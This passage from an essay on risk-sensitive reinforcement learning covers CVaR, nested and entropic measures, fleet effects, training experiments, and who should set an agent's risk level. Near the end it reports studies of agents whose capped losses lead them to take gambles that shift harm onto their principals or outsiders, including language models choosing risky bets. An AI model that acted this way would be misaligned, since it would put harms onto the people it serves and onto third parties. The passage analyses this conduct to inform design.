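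For other spectral measures, the weights shift as well as the levels. Moghimi and Ku start one example with 70% of the weight on CVaR at 0.4 and 30% on CVaR at 0.8. This becomes 73% at 0.5 and 27% at about 0.87 in one of the two next states, and 62.5% at 0.25 and 37.5% at 0.7 in the other. *Time-inconsistent multistage stochastic programs* (2011) also concludes that we must give up the idea of a constant risk profile when risk is measured only at the end.

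### Keeping to the plan

Coache and Jaimungal (2025), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Distortion Risk Measures*, say a main drawback of static objectives is that they produce precommitment strategies, which are optimal only from the starting point. This is a serious problem for a person who can't resist reconsidering, but it is easier for software, which can store its reward so far and follow the original plan. However, if an operator restarts the planner halfway through with α reset to 0.1, the agent will refuse the gamble at B.

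That agent isn't optimising a nested measure either, because it applies α = 0.1 to the distribution of the total remaining return, whereas a nested agent applies it to the values of the next states. Moghimi and Ku, in their work on actor-critic methods, warn that reusing a fixed level this way may maximise neither the static value nor the nested one. The approach is common in practice, so a paper that reports "CVaR at 0.1" may be describing any of three different agents.

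Nested measures make planning consistent. *Conditionally Elicitable Dynamic Risk Measures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Coache, Jaimungal and Cartea, 2022) uses the same numbers as Gagne and Dayan's problem, stated as costs. At every risk level up to 0.3, its nested agent plans to take the certain 0 and then does so. The drawback is that the worst tenth of the agent's episodes average 0 instead of 0.7.

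Even this consistency can fail when several plans tie. CVaR ignores improvements above rank α, so a plan can be optimal under nested CVaR and still include a poor choice in some later state. Moghimi and Ku point out that giving the plain average any positive weight removes the problem.

### Which measures are always consistent?

The entropic measure, which averages an exponential function of the return, gives the same value whether the agent applies it once or at every step. With β = −2, that value is about −3.1 for the 100-step episode. The exponential of a sum is a product, so rewards already received contribute only a common factor, and β stays the same throughout the episode.

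*Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions* (Kupper and Schachermayer, 2009) proves that a monotone, translation-invariant risk measure can be both law-invariant and time-consistent only if it belongs to the entropic family, including its limits, the average and the worst case. The proof assumes that information arrives over an unlimited number of steps, with new randomness at each, and that the measure assigns some risk to any possible loss. The average and the worst case are the only coherent members of the family. If the designer also gives up translation invariance, a counterpart of the theorem leaves only expected utility.

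The theorem doesn't apply to nested CVaR because nested CVaR isn't law-invariant over the whole episode. Its value depends on when the agent learns about its losses as well as on how large they are. Suppose a single random draw at the first step settled how many losses the 100-step episode would contain. The distribution of the return would be the same as before, but nested CVaR would be −3.0 instead of −10.

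For tasks with many steps, Majumdar and Pavone recommend applying a measure that satisfies their six axioms at every step. The resulting nested measure is law invariant at each step but generally not over the whole episode. They acknowledge that nested measures are harder to interpret than static ones and ask whether this tension is avoidable. If "easy to interpret" means that the value depends only on the distribution of the episode's return, Kupper and Schachermayer had already answered most of the question. A designer who uses CVaR has to choose between making it interpretable in this sense and making it consistent over time. Only the entropic family offers both, and it makes the agent's choices depend on the scale of the rewards.

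For an agent with a clear start and finish, static CVaR is usually easier to defend because its value of −3.0 is the average of a recognisable group of episodes, while the nested value of −10 is not. Nested measures make more sense when the agent must often replan from its current state or when episodes have no clear end.

### Fleets of agents

The same question arises when many agents act as a fleet, rather than one agent acting many times. For a single run at α = 0.1, policy C (which returns 110 with probability 0.99 and −500 otherwise) has a CVaR of 49, so the agent picks policy A, which always returns 60. The table shows the CVaR at α = 0.1 of the average return when several copies of the agent run C and fail independently.

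| Copies running C | CVaR at 0.1 of their average return |
|---|---|
| 1 | 49 |
| 10 | 49 |
| 13 | 59.5 |
| 14 | 62.6 |
| 100 | 91.6 |
| 1,000 | 100.3 |

With up to ten copies, pooling makes no difference, because the worst tenth of cases still includes every case with a failure. At 14 copies, the preferred option for the fleet switches from A to C. With 1,000 copies, C scores much better than A. About 10 copies fail on average, and about 16 fail in the worst tenth of cases, so failures reduce the fleet's result per run only slightly.

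If a designer gives each of 1,000 agents α = 0.1, they will therefore all choose A, although C would earn about 40 more per run even in the fleet's worst tenth of cases. An individual agent would need an α of about 0.63 to value C at 100.3.

These results depend on the failures being independent. If a single flaw makes every copy fail at once, the fleet's average return has the same distribution as a single run, its value falls back to 49, and A is the better choice. If only part of C's 1% failure probability comes from a shared flaw and the rest is independent, then with 1,000 copies A becomes the better choice once the probability of the shared flaw exceeds about 0.77%.

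Copies of one agent run the same software, so a designer shouldn't assume that most of their failures are independent. Testing many copies at once can miss a flaw they share. If the conditions that trigger the flaw arise on one day in a hundred, 1,000 successful runs on the same day count as a single test for it.

### Samuelson's repeated bets

In *Risk and Uncertainty: A Fallacy of Large Numbers* (1963), the economist Paul Samuelson described a colleague who refused an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100, but said he would accept a hundred such bets. Samuelson argued that this was inconsistent for someone who maximises expected utility and would refuse the single bet at any level of wealth that the series could produce. After 99 bets, such a person would refuse the last one, so they prefer 99 bets to 100. By the same reasoning, they prefer 98 to 99, and so on down to none.

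Like Samuelson's colleague, an agent that maximizes static CVaR at level 0.1 refuses one bet, which it values at −$100, but accepts a hundred, which it values at about +$2,400. Samuelson's argument doesn't apply to this agent, because the risk level it applies to the remaining bets changes as the bets proceed. By the last bet, it has usually done so well that losing can't put its total in the worst tenth of outcomes, which makes it indifferent to the bet, or so badly that its total will be in the worst tenth whether it wins or loses. In that case only the bet's average matters, so it accepts. The agent therefore has no general reason to refuse the hundredth bet, and Samuelson's backward reasoning depends on that refusal as its first step.

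The argument does apply to nested CVaR, which values the hundred bets at −$10,000, and to the entropic measure. An agent that applies nested CVaR run by run also rejects C however many independent runs there are, because the measure values each run of C at 49 and each run of A at 60. A designer who finds that absurd has a reason to doubt the nested objective.

The case for consistency is also weaker for a fleet than for a series of bets. If 1,000 copies run at the same time, no one can stop after the 999th, so it doesn't matter in practice if the plan would look worse halfway through.

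Samuelson was right that adding bets doesn't reduce the total risk. For one run of C, the worst tenth of outcomes average about 55 below the overall average. For the total of 1,000 independent runs, the worst tenth of totals average about 3,560 below the average total. The shortfall per run does shrink, to about 3.56, which helps an operator who collects all the returns and pays for all the failures.

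It doesn't help people who bear the losses individually. If C is a driving policy and −500 represents a crash, the passenger in the crashed car receives none of the gains from the other 999 runs. For that passenger, C is still a single run worth 49, however large the fleet is.

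## What happens when agents are trained on these measures?

Changing an agent's risk measure changes both which policy is best and how easily training finds it. Only the first effect mattered for policies A, B and C, because their returns were known. Experiments mix the two effects, but comparing agents trained on different measures helps to separate them. If a risk-averse agent earns a higher average return than an agent trained to maximise the average, then training on the average did not find the best policy for that measure. Likewise, if an agent trained on CVaR ends up with a worse CVaR than an average-maximising agent, then training on CVaR did not find the policy with the best CVaR.

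### Atari games

Dabney and colleagues ran the best-known early test in 2018, on six Atari games: Asterix, Assault, Breakout, Ms. Pac-Man, Q*bert and Space Invaders. They trained agents with CPW, CVaR at 0.1, and risk-averse and risk-seeking versions of Wang, and compared them with an agent that maximised the average. They scored every agent on average return, so the results show how risk weighting affects average performance but not how it affects an agent's worst episodes.

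Both risk-averse agents did much better than the average-maximising one on Asterix and Assault. CVaR at 0.1, the more averse of the two, did somewhat worse on Q*bert and Space Invaders. The risk-seeking agent did clearly worse than the average-maximising one on three of the six games, and CPW made almost no difference.

Ordinary training is meant to maximise the average score, so the gains on Asterix and Assault mean that it had missed policies with a higher average, and that training on CVaR happened to lead the agent towards them. Dabney and colleagues leave the reason open, but suggest that risk aversion may be a rule of thumb for staying alive longer, which brings more reward in many games. That would make it a useful training aid in some games, but higher average scores aren't evidence that the agents avoided bad outcomes. The agents also reapplied the same CVaR level at every step,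 which doesn't necessarily maximise either the static or the nested measure.

### Trading, medicine and simulated robots

Moghimi and Ku trained agents on static spectral measures and evaluated both the average and the tail of their returns. Each agent keeps track of its reward so far, as a static measure requires. Training alternates between setting a penalty for low returns, based on the agent's estimate of the return distribution under its current policy, and searching for the policy that does best under that penalty. For CVaR, the penalty applies to returns below the current VaR. The researchers prove that this process converges, though possibly not to the best policy.

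In one task, agents traded an asset whose price tends to return to its usual level. The table shows the average result of five training runs for each objective.

| Trained on | Average | CVaR at 0.5 | CVaR at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 1.43 | 0.03 | −1.36 |
| Half average, half CVaR at 0.2 | 1.11 | 0.26 | −0.68 |
| CVaR at 0.5 | 0.78 | 0.27 | −0.44 |
| CVaR at 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.21 |
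| CVaR at 0.2, reapplied at every step | 0.40 | 0.04 | −0.17 |

Here the results matched the theory. Training on CVaR at 0.2 removed most of the loss in the worst fifth of episodes but cut average profit by 61%. Training on the half-and-half mixture removed half of that loss and cut average profit by 22%. The agent that reapplied the level at every step did about as well as the static agent in the worst fifth of episodes but earned less on average.

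The pattern did not hold on a harder task, landing a simulated spacecraft in gusty wind. The agents trained on the average had a CVaR at 0.2 of −8.1. Those trained on CVaR at 0.2 did worse, at −13.5, and those trained on the half-and-half mixture did best, at −2.9. This suggests that a mixture is easier to train on than CVaR alone, but five runs per objective are too few to establish it. The gap of 10.7 between the mixture and CVaR alone is smaller than its standard error of about 11.3.

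Moghimi and Ku's work on actor-critic methods compared the average with mean-CVaR on a wider range of tasks. In the next table, "live" agents learned by acting in a simulator, and "recorded" agents learned only from a fixed set of past data. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 matches an expert. Mean-CVaR puts 60% of its weight on CVaR at 0.1 in the HIV task and 80% on CVaR at 0.2 in the others.

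| Task | Average return: trained on average | Average return: trained on mixture | CVaR: trained on average | CVaR: trained on mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment portfolio, recorded | 100.0 | 84.5 | 0.8 | 30.7 |
| HIV treatment, recorded | 71.8 | 76.0 | 37.3 | 43.7 |
| Running robot (HalfCheetah), live | 82.2 | 97.7 | 76.4 | 93.3 |
| Walking robot (Walker2D), live | 82.3 | 97.2 | 67.0 | 93.6 |
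| Hopping robot (Hopper), live | 100.1 | 101.2 | 95.3 | 99.1 |
| Running robot, recorded | 52.8 | 52.8 | 43.2 | 38.6 |
| Walking robot, recorded | 86.3 | 88.7 | 69.8 | 81.9 |
| Hopping robot, recorded | 68.3 | 54.2 | 56.6 | 43.4 |

Only the portfolio task shows a clear trade of average return for a better tail. The agent divided money between a US share fund, a gold fund and cash, and Moghimi and Ku tested it on price data from after the training period. Pure CVaR at 0.2 scored slightly higher in the tail than the mixture, at 33.2, but its results varied more between runs. The largest fall in portfolio value from a peak was 24% for both pure CVaR and the agent trained on the average, and 15% for the mixture.

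With the running and walking robots, live training on the mixture improved both the average and the tail, so the agents trained to maximise the average had again missed better policies. With the hopping robot and recorded data, the mixture made both worse, even though it was meant to protect the tail. Moghimi and Ku suggest that noisy estimates caused this, since few samples determine the lowest quantiles and the mixture gives those quantiles the most weight.

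### One language model for many risk levels

All of these agents have a risk level fixed during training. Liu and colleagues instead trained a single language model that takes the risk level α as an input. In each training round, they drew a batch of prompts and paired each with a risk level of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. The model wrote several answers to each prompt at that level. A reward model scored the answers, and a penalty lowered the score of any answer that the original model would have been much less likely to write.

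A small second network predicts the VaR of these scores for each prompt and level. If more than a fraction α of the answers score below its prediction, training lowers the prediction, and if fewer do, training raises it. The main model's objective is the shortfall formula for CVaR given earlier, with this prediction as the VaR. Another small network uses the level to blend five sets of adjustments to the main model's attention layers, which relate words to one another. This adds about 1% to the number of parameters and 8% to the training time.

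For comparison, Liu and colleagues trained a separate model at each fixed level, using an earlier method that learns from the lowest-scoring answers in a sample. The next table shows how these models did at levels they weren't trained for. The safety score is higher when a scoring model judges the answers less harmful. In the film task, the model completes a review, and the score is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the review is positive.

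| Model | Safety, CVaR at 0.2 | Safety, CVaR at 0.8 | Film, CVaR at 0.2 | Film, CVaR at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained at 0.3 | 7.01 | 9.12 | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Trained at 0.5 | 5.75 | 9.10 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| Trained at 0.7 | 5.47 | 9.16 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Trained at 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Single adjustable model | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |
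| No fine-tuning | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| No fine-tuning, level stated in the prompt | 0.98 | 1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |

The adjustable model was not trained at levels 0.2 or 0.8, but it nearly matched models trained at those levels, which scored 8.58 and 9.21 on safety. These experiments used a model with 70 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, but Liu and colleagues report comparable results for models with 2.8 billion and 8 billion.

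On the safety task, training at too lax a level was much worse than training at too strict a level. The model trained at 0.9 scored about 3 points lower than the model trained at 0.1 on the worst fifth of answers. It also scored lower on the worst 80%, where it should have had the advantage. The same happened on a third task, avoiding toxic text, though the difference on the worst 80% was very small.

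On film reviews the order reverses at 0.8, where the model trained at 0.9 scored 0.89 and the one trained at 0.1 scored 0.79. The size of this gap is doubtful. Scores varied between training runs by about 0.25, so with five runs the gap is smaller than its standard error. Also, if the worst fifth of a model's reviews average 0.29, the worst 80% can average at most (0.2 × 0.29 + 0.6 × 1)/0.8 = 0.82, even with a perfect 1 on all the others. A score of 0.89 is therefore impossible unless the two figures come from different sets of reviews. The five scores at 0.8 rise steadily with the training level, which would happen only once in 120 times if the two were unrelated, so the reversal may be real but is probably smaller than reported.

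### Why caution costs more in some tasks

An agent gives up more reward by being cautious when the same actions lead to both the best and the worst outcomes. A trader who holds a large stock of an asset gains most when the price recovers and loses most when it doesn't. This is why the trading and portfolio agents had to give up profit to reduce their worst losses.

In other tasks, the actions that cause bad outcomes also lower the average. The running robot loses 70 points with probability 0.1 at each step where it exceeds a speed limit. This average loss of 7 points per step gives even an agent that maximises the average a strong reason to slow down. Similarly, a robot that stays upright avoids both the random penalties for leaning and the early end of the episode after a fall.

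Caution lowered the language model's score on the safety task only slightly, but this may be because the score measures only how harmless the answers are and does not penalize vague or useless ones. Liu and colleagues warn that too much caution can make a model less helpful and its answers less varied. To find the full downside of a strict level, a designer would also have to measure how helpful the same answers are.

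### Stating the level in a prompt

Telling a model its risk level in words worked poorly. On the safety task, the model without fine-tuning scored only 0.98 at level 0.2 when the prompt stated the level, while the adjustable model scored 8.54. The average of the worst 80% of any set of answers is at least as high as the average of the worst 20%, so the prompted model's rise to 1.63 at level 0.8 doesn't show that it followed the instruction. The model without any instruction showed a similar rise. Liu and colleagues also trained a version that received α only as text in the prompt, which did worse than the versions in which α changed the parameters.

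One likely reason is that a risk level describes the spread of many possible answers, while a model writes one answer at a time. The model can't learn from ordinary text how an answer at 0.2 should differ from one at 0.4. Blending the outputs of two fixed-level models didn't solve the problem either. A blend of the models trained at 0.1 and 0.3 scored 7.20 at level 0.2, well below the 8.48 that the stricter model scored alone.

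### An objective in which the level has no effect

In theory, Liu and colleagues' stated objective has the same best model at every risk level, because it subtracts the penalty for departing from the original model before applying CVaR to each prompt separately. Suppose the original model gives a good answer (score 1) or a bad one (score 0) with equal probability, and the penalty is the logarithm of the new model's probability of giving that answer divided by the original model's. The average score after the penalty is highest when the new model gives the bad answer 27% of the time. The good answer then scores 1 − log(0.73/0.5) = 0.62 and the bad answer scores 0 − log(0.27/0.5) = 0.62, so CVaR is 0.62 at every risk level.

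The two scores are equal because the best model for the average makes an answer more likely until the penalty cancels its advantage. Every answer then has the same score after the penalty, so CVaR equals the average at every α. No other model can have a higher CVaR at any α, because CVaR never exceeds the average and this model already has the highest possible average. The differences between the fixed-level models must therefore come from their small size and how they were trained, rather than from the stated objective.

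Applying CVaR to each prompt separately also hides some failures. If a model always answers the same tenth of prompts harmfully and the rest well, the quality of its answers to any single prompt doesn't vary, so lowering α gives the harmful prompts no extra weight. A designer who cares about the worst answers across all users has to pool the prompts before computing CVaR.

*Risk-Averse Inference-Time Diffusion Model Alignment with Finite-Sample Guarantees* (Liang and Yu, 2026) uses a different objective, with the penalty outside the risk measure, to steer image generators without retraining them. The generator turns random noise into an image over many steps. At each step, the method draws several candidates and favours those likely to lead to a good final image, as judged by a mixture of the average and CVaR. In the two-answer example, subtracting the penalty from CVaR at 0.5 would reduce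 the bad answer's share from 27% to 12%, so the risk level does affect the result. In tests with Stable Diffusion, the method improved the tail while keeping the average competitive.

### Blindness to success

Training on CVaR can also fail because it discards most of the agent's experience. Standard methods run a batch of episodes, keep the worst fraction α and ignore the rest, so at α = 0.05 they learn from only 20 of every 400 episodes. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg et al., 2022) shows that the discarded episodes may be the ones the agent most needs.

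Their example is a maze with a short route and a long route to a target worth 16 points. The agent loses 1 point per step, up to a total of 32. In 20% of episodes, a guard on the short route also takes points, and the number taken follows an exponential distribution with an average of 32. The guard takes only 6.4 points per episode on average, so the short route has the higher average return. But in the worst 5% of episodes on that route, the guard takes an average of about 76 points, so an agent that maximises CVaR at 0.05 should take the long route.

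The standard CVaR agent never learned to do this. During training it took the long route in up to half of the episodes in a batch, but these successes were never among the worst 5%, so the training method never used them. In most batches, the worst 5% were all episodes in which the agent wandered until it had lost 32 points. The method updates the policy based on how far each episode falls below the VaR. When all the worst episodes have the same return, none falls below it, so the policy stops changing.

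Greenberg and colleagues call this blindness to success, and prove that training longer rarely helps. If a quarter of episodes share the lowest return, training at α = 0.05 with batches of 400 has less than a one-in-ten-million chance of escaping it within a million updates. Starting from an agent already trained to maximize average return doesn't help either, because that agent prefers the short route.

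The remedy has two parts. The risk level starts at 1 and falls gradually to its target, so early training includes the successful episodes. The method also runs more episodes under dangerous conditions, such as a guard who is present more often, and corrects for this when it estimates CVaR. The agent learned the long route when training combined both parts. With only the falling risk level, it learned the short route, and with only the extra dangerous episodes, it still did not learn from successful ones.

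The combined method also helped in a driving game, where the agent follows an erratic car that occasionally brakes hard. At α = 0.01, standard CVaR training produced a worse CVaR than training on the average. The combined method improved CVaR by 28% compared with the other two and avoided the rare accidents that the agent trained on the average had. In a third task, renting servers for a website, standard CVaR training kept eight servers running all the time. The combined method kept five and added more when demand rose, which gave a better CVaR and reduced the average less.

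To use the method, a designer must be able to control the training conditions and have some idea which ones are dangerous. That is realistic for a driving simulator but harder for a language model, whose most dangerous prompts may be ones nobody has thought of.

### Estimating a tail from a sample

Even a perfect training method depends on estimates, and estimates of the tail are less accurate than estimates of the average. In 1,000 episodes, policy C (110 with probability 0.99, otherwise −500) fails about 10 times, give or take 3. Each extra failure lowers the estimated average by 0.61 and the estimated CVaR at 0.1 by 6.1, so the standard error is about 1.9 for the average and 19 for CVaR. C's true CVaR is 49, but about a third of samples of this size contain eight or fewer failures. In those samples the estimated CVaR is above 60, and the agent would choose C over the safe policy A.

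At smaller levels the estimate is also biased. C's true CVaR at 0.01 is −500. If a sample of 1,000 episodes contains eight failures, the worst 10 include two successes and the estimate rises to −378. If it contains 12 failures, the estimate stays at −500. Over many samples, the estimates average about −424. Sample estimates of CVaR generally make returns look better than they are, and an agent that compares many policies tends to pick those whose estimates are too high.

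Very rare events may not appear in the data. An event with probability 1 in 100,000 has only a 9.5% chance of occurring in 10,000 episodes, and a designer needs about 300,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it. If it does occur in 10,000 episodes, its estimated probability is at least 1 in 10,000, which is at least ten times the true value. A measure with uncapped weights, such as Wang or proportional hazard, magnifies the difference between an estimate of zero and one that is far too high.

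### Learning a measure by minimising a score

Neural networks usually learn a quantity by having their predictions scored, with lower scores for better predictions. A quantity is statistically elicitable if there is a scoring rule for which only the correct value gives the lowest average score. The average return is elicitable because it minimises the average squared error. VaR at 0.1 is also elicitable, using a rule that penalises each unit of error nine times as heavily when the return falls below the prediction as when it lands above.

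CVaR has no such rule, as the running example shows. At level 0.1, policy C has a CVaR of 49, and so does a guaranteed return of 49. A rule for CVaR would therefore have to give its lowest average score to a prediction of 49 in both cases. If a fair coin toss decides which of the two the agent gets, the average score of any prediction is halfway between its scores in the two cases, so 49 must still score lowest. But the worst tenth of outcomes now contains one failure for every 19 returns of 49, so the CVaR is 21.55 and the rule gives the wrong answer.

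Tobias Fissler and Johanna Ziegel showed in 2016 that the problem disappears if the network predicts VaR and CVaR together. Once VaR is known, the shortfall formula turns CVaR into an ordinary average, which a network can learn. Coache and colleagues use this result to train agents on nested CVaR. One network predicts VaR in each state and another predicts the gap between VaR and CVaR. Their method learns from complete episodes alone, whereas earlier methods had to simulate many possible next steps from every state the agent visited. This matters when extra simulations are impractical or impossible. The approach extends to any mixture of finitely many CVaRs, with one extra quantile to predict for each level.

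A network can learn one family of coherent measures directly, the expectiles. An expectile uses the same unequal penalties as VaR but applies them to squared distances. When shortfalls are penalised nine times as heavily as gains, the expectile is the value at which the average gain above it is nine times the average shortfall below it. This gives 60 for A, 50 for B and 59.2 for C. Ziegel proved that expectiles that penalise shortfalls at least as heavily as gains are the only elicitable measures that are both coherent and law-invariant. Apart from the average, none of them is spectral. They are also harder to explain to the people affected, because an expectile isn't the average of any recognisable group of episodes.

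CVaR is hard to score on its own, but predicting VaR alongside it solves the problem, so the difficulty is not a reason to reject CVaR. It does affect testing, because a developer comparing how well two models predict tail risk can't rank them on their CVaR predictions alone and also needs their VaR predictions.

### Sensitivity to a single episode

Rama Cont, Romain Deguest and Giacomo Scandolo (2010), in *Robustness and Sensitivity Analysis of Risk Measurement Procedures*, found that subadditivity and robustness conflict. They call an estimate robust if a small change in the data-generating distribution, such as adding a small chance of extreme values, can't change the estimate much. Suppose 1,000 episodes of C include 10 failures, and the recorded return of one failure changes from −500 to −50,000. The estimated CVaR at 0.1 drops from 49 to −446, while the estimated VaR at 0.1 stays at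 110.

A spectral measure can't be both robust and subadditive, because robustness requires giving no weight to the most extreme ranks, where one episode can have any value, while subadditivity requires giving the worst ranks at least as much weight as any others. Cont and colleagues point out that averaging the quantiles over a middle range gives a robust alternative to CVaR. For C, the average over ranks 0.01 to 0.1 is 110, because this range leaves out every failure.

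Robustness is useful when an extreme number is probably an error, caused for example by a faulty sensor or a reward model that scores an unusual answer wrongly, but it is dangerous when the number is real, because the one episode that returned −50,000 may be the most important in the data. No formula can distinguish these cases, so a designer who trains on a coherent measure should have someone examine the few episodes that determine its value.

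## Who sets the risk level, and on what grounds?

Most of the training methods described so far take α as given, so someone has to choose it before training starts. With an adjustable model such as Liu and colleagues', someone can choose it each time the model is used. The choice can change which policy the agent picks. At α = 0.1, an agent rejects policy C (110 with probability 0.99, otherwise −500) and takes policy A's certain 60. At α = 0.2, it values C at 79.5 and chooses it. Whoever raises α from 0.1 to 0.2 has decided that someone will face a 1% chance of losing 500, and that may be the person who chose the level, a customer or a stranger.

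The choice of risk level could fall to the researcher who designs the training method, the developer who builds the agent, the firm that deploys it, the user who gives it tasks, or a regulator acting for the people who would bear the losses.

### Levels that come from experiments

Researchers often choose the first value of α. The experiments described earlier used levels from 0.01, in Greenberg and colleagues' driving game, to 0.9, for one of Liu and colleagues' language models, and nobody's money or health was at stake. These values are reasonable for comparing training methods, but they don't measure how much loss anyone ought to accept. Shen and colleagues support their CPW parameter with evidence about human preferences, but that evidence concerns how people choose in general, not what is tolerable in a particular task.

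Values such as 0.05 and 0.1 are also familiar cut-offs in statistics, which probably helps explain why they recur. A method that learns only from the tail can use ten times as many episodes at α = 0.1 as at α = 0.01, so a researcher who needs training to succeed has a practical reason to prefer the less cautious level.

This does no harm until a developer reuses the code for an agent whose purpose the original researcher didn't know. That agent will accept C if the developer copies 0.2 from a trading experiment, and refuse it if they copy 0.1 from an Atari experiment.

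### The agent as proxy or tool

Users know things about the stakes that nobody else does, such as whether losing 500 would be a nuisance or would mean missing the rent. In *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, a study funded by OpenAI, Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024) describe two ways to view an agent that acts for a user. The first is as a proxy that represents the user, as the executor of an estate does, and so should take the risks the user would take. The second is as an off-the-shelf tool meant to get good results. Its developer fixes its attitude to risk or allows a limited range, and users choose among versions whose track records they can compare.

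The right model depends partly on why people's attitudes to risk matter. Suppose a financial adviser secretly makes a very risky bet with a cautious client's retirement savings, and the client ends up slightly richer than they would have been with safe investments. If caution is only a means to having money, the client has lost nothing, but if the client also minds having risks taken with their savings, the adviser has harmed them despite the profit. The second view favours treating the agent as a proxy. So does any task in which the agent speaks in the user's name, such as writing their emails.

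Retirement saving shows why a tool for setting the risk level could help. Someone who makes the safe choice for every investment will very probably retire with much less, which may be the outcome they most wanted to avoid. Advisers therefore tend to offer expert-designed packages. Clatterbuck and colleagues use a menu of three portfolios from the brokerage Charles Schwab as their model. Between 1970 and 2014, the conservative portfolio would have returned 8.1% a year with a maximum loss of 14%, and the aggressive one 10% a year with a maximum loss of 44.4%. Most users could choose between those descriptions more easily than between two values of α. The menu also excludes the extremes of all shares and all bonds.

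A proxy can be dangerous even if it copies its user perfectly, because the user may care about only some of the losses. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who is extremely averse to being late. The passenger's car drives 30 miles per hour over the speed limit to give the best chance of arriving on time. If the return counts lateness but not the danger to other people, a smaller α makes the car more reckless.

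Many users' choices can also combine to harm other people. In Chicago, traffic sometimes goes 20 miles per hour over the limit, and cautious drivers have to speed because driving much slower than everyone else is dangerous. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest that large numbers of risk-tolerant agents could put similar pressure on cautious people in markets, for example by raising prices through speculation.

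### What developers answer for

A developer can collect results from all its users, so it usually knows far more than any one user about how often the agent fails. But it sees those results pooled, and pooling independent runs makes C look much safer. At α = 0.1, a developer looking at a large fleet would therefore choose C, while a user looking at one run would choose A.

Clatterbuck and colleagues argue that developers are still responsible when they let users set the risk level. They borrow an example from the philosopher Sven Nyholm, in which an adult plans a bank robbery and supervises a child who carries the gun. The adult bears most or all of the responsibility, because the adult is in charge and understands why robbery is wrong. Today's AI agents can't answer for their actions in that sense either, so responsibility falls on the people who design and supervise them.

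Who those people are depends on the arrangement. Two crashes in 2016 illustrate this, if Clatterbuck and colleagues' assumptions about them are right. In the first, a Tesla in autonomous mode collided with a truck. The driver had been told to supervise the car, so it could make sense to hold the driver accountable. In the second, a Google car hit a bus. Its passenger could not supervise the car, while Google's engineers monitored it and updated its software. Google accepted some of the responsibility.

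Between copying the user completely and giving every agent the same fixed attitude, Clatterbuck and colleagues list five intermediate arrangements:

- The agent copies the user, but within limits.
- The agent starts from a default and adjusts partway towards the user.
- The agent follows the attitudes common in the user's demographic group.
- The user picks from a menu of fixed attitudes.
- The developer fixes the attitude but varies it with the stakes or the type of task.

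They recommend that developers set limits, partly because an agent that copies its user exactly may reduce the developer's legal liability without removing its moral responsibility for supplying a tool that makes reckless acts easier. Developers also have a duty to test agents at different risk levels before release. Developers who don't find out the risks are negligent, and those who know the risks but take too few precautions are reckless. For a travel assistant, the published results might include the percentage of flights missed and average time spent in airports.

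A developer who doesn't know a user's attitude to risk still has to choose a default. The philosopher Lara Buchak proposes assuming the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. She argues that a driver who discovers that the rear seatbelts are broken needs the passengers' permission before driving them anyway, but can fix the belts and arrive late without asking.

Clatterbuck and colleagues object that too much caution also deprives people of something they value. If 1,000 users would each run C once, a default of A costs them about 43,900 in total and spares about ten of them a loss of 500. Clatterbuck and colleagues also point out that treating losses as much more important than missed gains already assumes strong risk aversion, so the default partly reflects the developer's own attitude. The objection is good when the users who might lose 500 would also collect the gains, but much weaker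 when the losses fall on outsiders, who would give up nothing if the agent chose A.

### Firms that can lose only so much

The firm that deploys an agent usually knows the task best and collects the profit, but its own losses can be much smaller than the damage. If it goes bankrupt, other people bear the rest. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) studies a similar gap between an agent and its principal, the person or firm it acts for. The agent has a budget that rises and falls with its rewards, and its task ends if the budget reaches zero. If a loss exceeds the budget, the agent loses only what it has left, and the principal may have to bear the remainder.

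In the main example, an assistant tries to keep a user satisfied, and the user will leave if their satisfaction falls to zero. The user has 10 points of satisfaction left, and the assistant has one answer to give.

| Answer | Possible rewards | Average for the principal | Average for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 with probability 0.9, otherwise −20 | 7 | 8 |
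| Very detailed answer | 10 with probability 0.95, otherwise −100 | 4.5 | 9 |

The agent gives the very detailed answer because a loss of 100 reduces its reward by only 10. It maximises the ordinary average of the rewards it can receive, and nobody designed it to seek risk. Raising the penalty from 100 to 1,000 has no effect, because the agent would still lose only 10.

The principal can instead reward an outcome that only a safe action produces. Here, a bonus of more than 8 for a neutral reaction would make the agent ask for more detail. If the agent couldn't ask for more detail, changing the reward for mild dissatisfaction from −20 to 1 would raise the moderate answer to 9.1 and rule out the worst outcome when the budget is low, although Jarne Ornia and colleagues say no change to the rewards could do so. However, this change would also reward the agent for annoying the user.

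The agent's planning horizon also has a large effect on how much risk it takes. An agent with a small budget becomes very cautious when many rounds remain, because running out of budget would mean losing all its later rewards, but it takes risks when few rounds remain. A principal who cares about the long run but gives the agent a short horizon can therefore unintentionally make it reckless.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues also had language models play a small game, as an illustration rather than a statistical test. The player starts with $1 and has three rounds. In each round, it chooses between a certain $1 and an even chance of winning or losing $10, and the game ends if it runs out of money. Three reasoning models, OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose the gamble in the first round when they had time to reason, but chose the certain $1 when told to reason as little as possible.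 Two models without built-in reasoning also chose the certain $1. With ten rounds, every model did.

The models that reasoned more carefully gambled first, which is correct for a player whose money can't fall below zero. That strategy gives an average final balance of $6.88, compared with $6.50 for taking the dollar first. But an owner who had to pay every loss in full would end with an average of $1.25 under the same strategy, compared with $4 for taking the dollar three times.

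A strict risk level doesn't close this gap. Suppose the firm that runs C goes bankrupt after losing 100, leaving other people to bear the remaining 400. In the firm's accounts, C returns either 110 or −100, so its CVaR at 0.1 is 89 instead of 49. The firm's agent would prefer C to A at any α above 0.042, compared with 0.122 when the whole loss counts. The firm could truthfully say that its agents use α = 0.05 and still run C. Someone has to make sure that the return includes the losses of people outside the firm before the risk level can protect them.

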